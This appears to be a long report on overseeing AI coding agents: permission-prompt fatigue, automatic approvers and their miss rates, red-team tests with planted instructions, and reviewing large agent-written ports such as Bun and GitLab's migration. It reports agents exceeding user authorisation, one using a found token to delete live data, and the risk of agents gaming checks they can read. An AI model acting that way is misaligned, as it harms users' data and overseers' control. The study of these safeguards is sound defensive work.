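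A permission prompt should hold a person's attention better than a dial holds a pilot's, because it requires a response, but the person can click to approve an action without examining it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers were reporting their own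 habits, though people rarely overstate how careless they are.

Some tools offer to stop asking about a type of command once the user has approved it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button can make an approval permanent even if the user gave it only because they were tired.

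### Approving 97% of prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

Users may well approve requests without reading them, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. If 2 prompts in every 1,000 are for something dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who objects only to danger will approve 99.8% of them, and a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. Both figures are higher than the 97% that users actually approve. OpenAI's automatic approver, which isn't subject to fatigue, passes about 99% of the requests it reviews. Some of the 3% that users reject are probably harmless too, such as a request to run a slow test suite at a bad moment.

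Plans also give people more to object to. A plan contains many choices the user may dislike, and rejecting it is a normal way to get a better one, whereas a request to list the files in a folder leaves nothing to discuss. The 39% does show that users readily reject something they understand and care about. To test whether they read permission prompts, someone has to insert one that they should reject.

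### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic ran this experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

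The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic approver blocked 937, or 89%. It missed only 6 of the commands that the testers caught, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed the same.

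The testers had nothing of their own at stake in an environment built for the study, and some may have assumed, correctly, that they couldn't break anything important. A developer whose agent could reach a customer database would probably read the prompts more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the results to justify making that product the default.

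People did better in independent experiments, but the conditions made it easier to stay alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests.

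Seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of bounds, though, and half of Hossain's requests were unsafe, so people who had just refused one request had good reason to read the next. In ordinary programming, hundreds of harmless prompts may come between two dangerous ones, and judging by the research on complacency, that is when people would perform worst. The experiments also used different people and tasks, so the rarity of dangerous prompts may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's 13.6% is probably too low for a careful developer working on something valuable. But even in Yan's much easier conditions, people let through four in ten of the actions they should have stopped.

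### What the prompt leaves out

Even someone who reads every approval prompt may not learn enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command, not what it will do to the user's files. If an agent asks to run a setup script, the prompt gives the script's name, but the user is approving everything inside it.

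The evidence may also be several steps earlier. In one of Hossain's examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the individual invoice lines into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful person could easily approve the request.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt, each on 20 people who made 12 decisions.

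| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

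The most informative prompts cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but people took about twice as long to respond to them. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. A dozen decisions are also too few to show whether people would still read such prompts after the first fifty.

Asking people for approval less often didn't make them more careful in Yan's experiment. For one group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of bounds. This group approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% among participants who decided on every action. Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114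 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that whatever still reaches them must be acceptable. An 18-action session is too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts might help more over a full working day.

### How an automatic approver decides

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started with an automatic approver, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In the design Anthropic explained in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, because version control makes the edits easy to review. Most other actions, including commands and requests to outside services, go to the approver.

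The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. Heumann's reviewing agent had that problem with the other agents' comments. The approver also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, since these could contain planted instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. As a result, the approver sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

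The decision has two stages. First the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. In Anthropic's tests, this stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anything it flags therefore goes to a second stage, where the model reasons about the action before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one rarely runs.

The model has to judge what the user authorised as well as whether the action is dangerous. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. By that standard, Andrew's question about the gym's waiting list didn't authorise the agent to remove anyone from it. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the model should never approve,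 such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions must run the command personally or leave the automatic mode.

When the approver blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If the agent is running with no user to ask, the program stops, so someone who left it working overnight will find the job unfinished.

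OpenAI's approver for Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In their illustration of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found another way to proceed four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and should complement good sandbox design. Actions inside the sandbox are not reviewed, so users should not put anything there that they can't risk losing.

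### How often the approver is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its approver blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Because that is only about nine misses in a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

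Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the approver would miss about 3 of the dangerous actions (17%) and block about 40 of the harmless ones (0.4%). A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions would miss about 17 of the 20.

| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approver | About 3 | About 40 |
| Person with the testers' catch rate | About 17 | Not known |

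The approver would block about 57 actions, 40 of them by mistake. That is tolerable because after a mistaken block the agent usually only has to try again.

The comparison is rough because the approver's 17% comes from actions that agents really took, while the testers' 13.6% comes from planted commands. On the planted commands, the approver missed only 11%, which would mean about 2 misses in the example. The 52 real cases might also have been easier for people, since some were collected because an employee refused the action. The example assumes 20 dangerous actions. If there were only two, the approver would probably catch both, but it would still block about 40 harmless actions.

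False alarms can also make an approver look more useful than it is. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the approver is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto could have seen the same figure without any dangerous actions. To learn whether the blocks were useful, someone would have to look at what the agent was trying to do.

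Later tests generally found lower miss rates. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks and failures into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to improve the approver, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved approver caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version would have caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates of its own, but lists problems that the makers of approvers still face, such as how to get a user's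 informed consent without interrupting a task that runs for days.

OpenAI's approver denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. Each company used its own test cases, so we can't tell from these figures whose approver is better. Trębacz and colleagues say their approver isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

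Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to compare the two companies' products on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the approver on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But when Anthropic's latest models ran in bypass mode, with no approver, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the models, so the test is weak evidence for Anthropic's approver. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

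### An independent test that found 81% missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first published independent evaluation of Anthropic's approver. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs and restarting services. Each request made the user's aim clear but left some doubt about which items it covered or how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. The approver blocked 27 of those 142 and missed the other 115 (81%).

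Anthropic's 17% came from 52 actions that people had noticed in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests where permitted and forbidden targets were hard to tell apart. They also counted every change the agent made, and 37% of those were edits to project files, which the approver isn't meant to examine. Those edits explain only part of the gap, since the approver still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues conclude that the two results reflect different workloads and don't contradict each other.

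The false alarms also suggest that 81% isn't a typical miss rate. Over the whole test, the approver blocked about 20% of authorised actions. At that rate in everyday use, it would block nearly 2,000 of the 9,980 harmless actions in the earlier example, and hardly anyone would leave it switched on. The 81% figure also describes a version that Anthropic has since improved. Ji and colleagues didn't test human approvers, so their result doesn't show that manual approval would have done better.

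It does identify the same weakness Anthropic found in its own 52 cases, which is judging how far the user's permission extends. An approver that misses 17% of overeager actions when the work is well defined may miss most of them when the request is vague. "Delete these four branches from my machine" leaves the agent and the approver much less to guess than "clean up old branches".

### Harm in real sessions

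Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic approver.

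This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons based on harm in people's own work. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had a million sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would be 63 harmful sessions. If they flagged 3,000 automatic sessions, perhaps because they also flagged attempts that the approver had blocked, 2.4% would be 72. The automatic mode would then have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

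Users had also chosen which mode to work in, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. One of the Gusto engineers in Vorwerck's article normally uses the automatic approver but, as Anthropic recommends, checks every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, and would look worse even if the two kinds of approval were equally good. Randomly assigning similar users to the two modes would settle the question, but many companies would reasonably object to an experiment on their live systems.

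### Judging an action by its effects

Automatic approvers are also less reliable when they are shown a command without its consequences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code, because each project defines what the command does.

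Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the project with no network access. It then gives an approving model a short report of what changed, which files the command read and whether it tried to connect to anything. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approver, 14.8% with Anthropic's system and 6.7% with Caper. In another 102 tasks, the requested command would also destroy a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these with Anthropic's system and 7.8% with Caper, and Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the command was harmless. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because both the agent and the approving model came from other companies. The researchers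 also built the second set of tasks themselves, around the problem Caper is meant to solve. Still, their results and Hossain's suggest that people and models both make better decisions when shown what an action would do.

Trial runs work only for effects that stay inside the sealed copy. PocketOS's database was on Railway's servers, so a trial run could have revealed an attempt to contact Railway, but not that the command would delete the database and its backups.

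### Which approvals to keep

Several customers in Vorwerck's article still manually approve a few kinds of action. An engineer at Nuro uses the automatic approver for all coding but reads each code review before it goes out under his name. A manager at Garner Health set the automatic approver not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic picked these customers, but developers in general seem to want something similar. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

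A few prompts a day about sending messages or changing live systems would be much easier to take seriously than hundreds about listing folders. Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts won't be enough alone, so each one should also show what will change, who will see it and whether anyone can undo it. If the web shop's agent asks to "run send_invoices.py", the developer may well click yes. "Email 4,000 customers their invoices; this cannot be undone" gives the developer a clear reason to check before approving.

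## How can people check work too large to read?

Nobody read the whole Bun port before it became the main version, and other large jobs are also too big to read in full. *The Ten-Thousand-File Codemod*, a tianpan.co blog post about making one kind of change across a huge program, calculates that reading 10,000 changed files would take over 300 hours at two minutes each, which is hardly enough time for a careful review. The post warns that in practice reviewers click through the first two hundred files and then approve the change, which makes unchecked code look checked.

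People can test a program too large to read, compare its output with the old version's, have other agents look for faults, read a sample, or release it to a few users first. Each method misses different faults, and the published mistakes from two projects, Bun and a migration at GitLab, show how.

### What a million checks missed

The port passed well over a million checks before the merge, but by July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed.

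One of them came from a check that also did other work. Programmers often add lines that stop a program if something has gone wrong. Rust's `debug_assert!` does this only in debug builds, the versions programmers use to find mistakes. Release builds, which users download, normally leave it out to save time. Zig's `assert` looks much the same, but whatever is inside its brackets runs in every build.

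In Bun, one `assert` contained code that the program needed to run. It added a file to the records Bun uses to update a web page while a programmer edits it, then checked that the file was in the right place. The agents translated the line almost word for word, but release builds removed the check along with the code inside it. As a result, live updates broke in some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages. Similarly, if the web shop's program saved an invoice only as part of the line "check that saving this invoice returns number 1", removing that line would mean the invoice was never saved. Debug builds of Bun kept the check and worked correctly, so testing them could not have revealed the fault.

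Sumner traces most of the 19 regressions to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The table shows the four he describes. The third involved the temporary value that had survived until the merge.

| What the code did | What changed in Rust | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did some work inside a check | Release builds left out the check and the work | Live updates failed in some React projects |
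| Read text two bytes at a time | A leftover byte stopped the program, where Zig had ignored it | Some text with an odd number of bytes caused a crash |
| Stored long file names in blocks | Each block held 64 names, not 2,048, and Rust stopped the program when it ran past the end | Very large projects crashed |
| Turned markers such as `<r>` into colours | It looked for markers after inserting the text, not before | The name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

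These faults were also likely to escape review. The reviewing agents compared the Rust code with the Zig original, so a line that closely matched the original would look correct.

The number of checks is also a poor measure of how much a suite covers. Bun's tests average about 23 checks each, but a test that repeats one operation a thousand times can add a thousand checks without covering anything new. Tests written by outsiders can help, because other people worry about different things. According to jarred and colleagues, Bun 1.4 came with another 1,517 tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to match.

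A failed test doesn't always mean the new program is worse. One Bun test supplied a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old version couldn't read anything so deep. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file, so it failed the test. Somebody then had to change the test or bring back the limit. Cases like this may explain some of the altered tests that critics complained about when heise covered the merge. Changed tests still deserve a person's attention first, because a weakened test can hide every fault it used to catch.

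tianpan.co suggests some automatic protection. A program can count the checks in each test file before and after the change, and measure whether the tests still run as much of the code. It can also reject any change outside the files the agent was given. The agents should see only the error messages, because an agent that can read the checking program may find a way to satisfy it without doing the job.

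Tests only cover cases somebody thought of, so Bun's team also uses fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. By July the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and settings files, 100 billion times. This led to about 15 pull requests, few enough to read properly, which agents wrote and people reviewed. But this kind of fuzzing doesn't detect errors that don't cause a crash, such as the wrong tax on an invoice.

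### Running old and new side by side

When an agent rewrites a program, the old version can show what the new one should output for inputs that no test covers. Comparing compiled bytes rescued the decompilation of *Modern Warfare 2*, but most migrations change the bytes on purpose, so people have to compare how the two programs behave instead. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* recommends replacing one part of a program at a time, once the new part's output matches the old part's byte for byte, and using it for a while before starting on the next.

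GitLab (2026) did something similar on a live service. The company hosts code and sells some of the AI tools it used, but its account is unusually frank about what went wrong. Three people and several agents moved 121 rate limits to a new system. Rate limits cap how often someone can do things like try to sign in or post a comment. Every request to GitLab's main program passes through this code, so a bad mistake could have locked out many people.

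Before anyone wrote code, agents drafted a specification for each piece of work, other agents looked for problems in it, and a person had to step in if two rounds of review didn't resolve them. The project produced 14 specifications and more than 30 sets of code changes. A person can read a specification in minutes, and a mistake in one can affect everything that agents build from it.

The new system then ran in shadow mode, making its own decision about each request while only the old system's decision took effect. The team compared the two, and when the decisions matched, the new system took over gradually. The first five limits went from 1% of traffic to 10% and then 50% on 4 May, and to 100% the next day.

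Every decision in that first group matched, which made the engineer Bob Van Landuyt suspicious. A rate limiter does nothing visible until someone goes over the limit, so if nobody does, two systems can agree even if one is broken. Van Landuyt set out to create enough traffic to exceed the limits.

The second group covered 95 places in the code. It ran in shadow mode for days and its results appeared to match the old system's, but when the team switched it on, a small share of users got an error. For some users who weren't logged in, the new code had put three values into two slots, and one value had overwritten the identifier that the limit depended on. The fault had got through the specification, the adversarial review, the automatic code review and the gradual release.

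The comparison had detected it. The dashboard showed that this limit disagreed with the old one, but gave the disagreement the same label as the ordinary differences between the two systems, and nobody acted on it. Suppose two systems make a million decisions and differ on 1,000 for harmless reasons of timing. If a fault adds 20 more, the total barely changes. But sorting the differences by limit and type of user might show that those 20 were all the requests from people who weren't logged in. So even a high overall rate of agreement is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

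Comparison also can't reveal a part that nobody moved. In mid-May the engineer Max Woolf checked the work against the full list and found that 17 of the 121 limits were missing from the plan. Claude and the team had both overlooked them, and the team hadn't asked anyone to keep count. This check took the least effort of any in the project because it only required comparing two lists. By mid-June all 121 limits ran on the new system.

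Running two systems takes more capacity than running one. GitLab's rate limiters keep their counts in a shared database, which had some spare capacity but not enough for twice the load, and the team had to raise the database's connection limit in stages. Some work can't run twice at all. If the web shop ran its old and new invoice programs side by side, every customer would get two emails. The new program would have to save its invoices in a folder instead of emailing them, which would leave the sending untested.

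### Releasing to a few users first

Releasing a new version gradually limits how many people a fault can reach, but it also makes the fault harder to detect. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and a fault affects one in 10,000 of them. With 1% of the traffic, the new version would handle 10,000 requests on the first day and fail about once. There is a 37% chance that it wouldn't fail at all, so a team that moves to 50% after a day without failures may have just been lucky.

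People need a fast, reliable way to switch back to the old version. GitLab turned its new system off as soon as errors appeared, and shipped a fix two days later. It had used one pair of switches for all 95 places, which saved a great deal of work but presumably meant that one bad limit would force it to turn off the whole group. Turning the new version off also doesn't repair damage it has already done, such as any bad records it has stored.

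Bun's users could go back to the last Zig version. The team also offered the port as an optional test release and put it into Claude Code about two months before the stable release. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in a copy of Claude Code, so the port was running on a huge number of computers. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". That is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code relies on work, but one program won't use everything in a toolkit that size.

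Prisma, which hosts databases and apps, ran a more targeted test of the Rust version of Bun by recreating situations in which the old version had failed. The old version had leaked memory on Prisma's service and failed to recover database connections after a pause. The Rust version handled all of these situations, and Prisma launched a public test of its hosting service on it. Other users could test a replacement the same way if they keep a list of the old program's failures.

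### What a sample can prove

Someone who can't read all 1,448 files in the port can read a random sample of 100. If none of those has a fault, about 3% of all the files, or 43, could still be faulty. At that fault rate, the chance of picking 100 good files would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n clean results, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

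Reading more files helps, but slowly. If a reader checked a sample of 300 files and found no faults, the upper limit on the share of faulty files would fall to 1%, or about 14 files. If only one file were faulty, a reader would need to open 1,376 of the 1,448 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every fault. Someone who spots only half of them could read 100 files and find nothing even if 6% of all the files, about 87, were faulty. The vanishing check in Bun is the sort of line a good programmer could read several times without seeing anything wrong. If Bun's 19 known regressions were in 19 different files, even a perfect reader checking 100 random files would miss all of them about a quarter of the time.

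A random sample is much better at finding mistakes that agents make repeatedly than one-off mistakes. If one file in ten contains the same mistake, a random sample of 30 files has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Once reviewers recognize the mistake, they can search for the other cases instead of reading every file. For example, a programmer who knows that code inside Rust's `debug_assert!` doesn't run in release builds by default can search for every place the program uses it.

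tianpan.co recommends sampling from each kind of change separately, since a random selection from the whole program might contain none of the rare, awkward cases. For the most repetitive changes, it suggests having an ordinary script do the work. A script makes the same change every time, so a person who checks its rules has in effect checked all 5,000 places where it applies them. An agent may handle the 5,000th differently from the first.

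### Does a second copy of the model make the same mistakes?

The Bun port relied heavily on Claude reviewing Claude. Working in a separate context helped the reviewers catch real faults, such as the memory block released too early, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If Claude tends to miss that release builds drop `debug_assert!`, two more copies may well miss it too.

Suppose a port contains 100 faults and each reviewer misses one in five. If reviewers made their mistakes independently, 4 faults would get past two reviewers and about 1 would get past three. Now suppose that 10 of the faults are of a kind the model never recognises, and that each reviewer still misses one in five of the rest. About 14 faults would then get past two reviewers, about 11 would get past three, and 10 would still get past a hundred.

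Models from different companies share many mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four answers to choose from, chance would produce that a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% can't be applied to a port, because reviewing code is different from answering test questions and those models are now old. But the result is a good reason to doubt that a second company's model provides an independent opinion.

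The evidence from 2026 is less systematic but supports the same conclusion. When one professional in Ma and colleagues' study had agents criticise each other's analysis, all the agents missed the circular reasoning. GitLab's reviewing agents let the overwritten identifier through. Sumner didn't compare Claude's reviews with those of another model or a person, so nobody knows how many of the 19 regressions a different reviewer would have caught.

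A reviewing agent is more useful when it reports a problem than when it reports none. If it reports that a block of memory is released twice, someone can check that claim in a few minutes. If it reports no problems, the code could be good, or the reviewer could have the same blind spot as the author. Compilers, fuzzers and the old program are better checks on an agent's work than another agent is, since they don't depend on what the model knows.

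### The argument over Bun's code

Sumner's account describes a long series of bugs in the old version that Bun's tests had missed. Kelley, Zig's creator and a critic of the port, asks why anyone should then trust the same tests to catch the mistakes in a million lines of new code that no person had reviewed.

A test suite that missed many of Bun's old bugs can still help check the translation to Rust, partly because the two kinds of mistake are different. The old bugs often appeared only in rare circumstances, such as when a user's code closed a connection while Bun was still writing to it. Tests seldom create those conditions, but Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes such bugs. An ordinary translation mistake is more likely to give a wrong answer every time, which a test can catch. Kelley is right that the tests can't be enough by themselves, though, as the regressions proved.

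Kelley also argues that teams get rid of bugs by spending time on them, whatever the language, and that Bun's team hadn't. Sumner replied with evidence that the team had started fuzzing in November 2025, while Kelley remembered its members saying on calls that they did none. Both may be right about different times. Kelley also points out that some of the improvements Sumner reported had little to do with Rust. For example, Bun's program file shrank by about 20% on Linux and Windows, but Sumner himself attributes part of that to separate work on unused data and duplicated code.

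Other critics focus on code marked "unsafe". Rust's compiler can't check everything, so programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe and take responsibility for it themselves, usually to call a library written in another language. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks. It estimated that the team could turn about 9,300 into ordinary checked code and that about 4,000 would have to stay. Bitfield Consulting takes the total as a sign that the real work was only beginning.

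Sumner replies that unsafe code made up about 4% of the Rust code in July, and that 78% of the unsafe blocks were a single line. Bun will always need some unsafe code because it depends on large C and C++ libraries. The Zig code had no markers for its risky parts, so nobody could have counted them. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a blog post drafted with the help of two AI models, makes a similar case for Rust but warns that the compiler does not account for how Bun's JavaScript engine manages memory. It adds that a thorough clean-up in Zig could have achieved some of the same benefits, and that nobody knows which option would have been cheaper.

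The 13,365 blocks are best seen as a list of places to look. At five minutes each, checking the 4,000 permanent ones would take about 330 hours, which three people could do in three weeks. Nobody could do that for a million lines. More worryingly, the audit found that some functions labelled safe were not. A reviewer who reads only the unsafe blocks would miss the faults in those functions.

By Sumner's count, the new version fixed 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release, compared with the 19 regressions. In one test, after building the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB. The port looks like an improvement for users, even though Bun's own team did the counting and not every fix required Rust. But 19 was only the number of regressions known in July. The notes for the next release, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), list at least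 five more things that version 1.4.0 had broken. The notes don't attribute these regressions to the port, and 1.4.0 also added many new features, so some or all may have had other causes.

### Maintaining code that nobody read

Sumner expects the team to manage well because anyone who understood the Zig code will recognise the Rust. In his example, the two versions of a function have the same steps in the same order, and even the same comments.

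That advantage has a drawback. A commenter on the Zig forum, discussing Kelley's post, argued that a traditional rewrite would have produced good Rust code, whereas Bun spent $165,000 going deeper into technical debt, meaning shortcuts that a team must fix later. Tidying the code should reduce that debt, but the more the agents tidy it, the less it will look like the program the team remembers, and somebody will eventually have to learn the new structure. With Krieger's port at Anthropic, this problem arose immediately because the port came with a new design.

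Teams have always had to maintain code they didn't write. tianpan.co gives the example of an awkward file written in 2017 by an engineer who has since left, in a style nobody else adopted. But when an agent wrote the code, perhaps nobody ever understood it, and the agent no longer has the context in which it made its choices. Written rules, specifications and records of past decisions can partly make up for this. GitLab has its 14 specifications, and Bun has its porting guide and the old Zig files.

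A team could test whether it understands its new program before an emergency. For instance, someone could plant a fault in a copy of the code and ask an engineer to find it with an agent's help, then plant a different fault and ask the engineer to find it without the agent. If the engineer succeeds only with the agent, the team will depend on it for future repairs.

### When checking takes longer than writing

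GitLab found that once agents wrote the specifications and code, the bottlenecks were review, rollout decisions, and the attention of the people running the system. The company calls this a much better problem to have. It also quotes Woolf, who concluded "I could've done this faster myself" after going round in circles with an agent one day.

If agents produce 30 pull requests a day and a team can properly review 12, the backlog grows by 18 a day. After two working weeks it reaches 180, which would take the team 15 days to clear even if the agents stopped. Most teams will start reviewing faster to avoid this, and the earlier experiments with permission prompts give little reason to expect that people will stay careful when they do.

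A better approach is to use automated checks so that fewer items enter the queue. According to a post on tianpan.co, when the travel company Airbnb migrated nearly 3,500 test files, a program put each file through a fixed series of checks and returned it to the model whenever one failed. After four days 97% had passed, and about 100 files were left for people to finish. The whole job took six weeks instead of an estimated year and a half. The post recommends limiting retries, perhaps to ten, and then handing the file to a person along with the reason it kept failing.

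People can then spend their time on the rules, the checks, the hard cases and a sample of the rest. GitLab similarly grouped 95 changes under one pair of switches instead of making 95 separate decisions. This approach only works if the checks are good, and building them takes skilled people too. When the checks aren't good enough, the team can have the agents wait. A queue limit of, say, 20 unreviewed changes would leave some agents idle, but reviewers would still have time to read the changes they receive.

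## Who answers for what an unsupervised agent does?

If an unsupervised agent deletes somebody else's data, the company that set it to work will usually have to answer for it first, because nobody can sue the agent. Whether the person who lost the data can also get compensation from the agent's maker depends on where they live, whether it was personal or business data, and what they can prove.

### One deletion, four parties

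Suppose the web shop prints customers' photos on mugs and also keeps sales records for several potters who sell through its site. One evening a developer tells an agent to "clear out the old test data" and goes home, leaving an automatic approver in charge. The agent's access doesn't let it delete some of the files, so it searches the machine, finds a token created for another purpose, and uses it to delete a storage volume that it mistakes for a test copy. By morning a potter has lost two years of sales records and a customer has lost the only copies of her wedding photos. This example is closely based on the accident at PocketOS.

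| | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The request didn't say which data was old | List the exact folders to delete |
| The shop | Its machine held a token that could delete live data | Remove the token and keep backups elsewhere |
| The agent's maker | Agents sometimes use tokens they come across | Block tokens that the user didn't supply |
| The model's developer | The same, from its own tests and incident reports | Train the model to stop and ask |

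The last two are often one company, though they weren't in the PocketOS case.

A court deciding whether someone was negligent looks at the kind of harm they risked, even though nobody in the table could have predicted this particular deletion. Anthropic had published an example of an agent searching for tokens by March 2026, and the deletions at Replit and PocketOS made the news. By the end of 2026, neither a toolmaker nor a company that runs agents overnight could easily argue that nobody could have imagined such an accident.

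The shop could have prevented the loss most cheaply by keeping a separate backup, which would have saved the data whatever the agent did. But a backup protects only one shop, while a toolmaker that blocks borrowed tokens protects all its customers, including careless ones. The developer had the least control, though a clearer request would have helped.

### Blaming the agent in California

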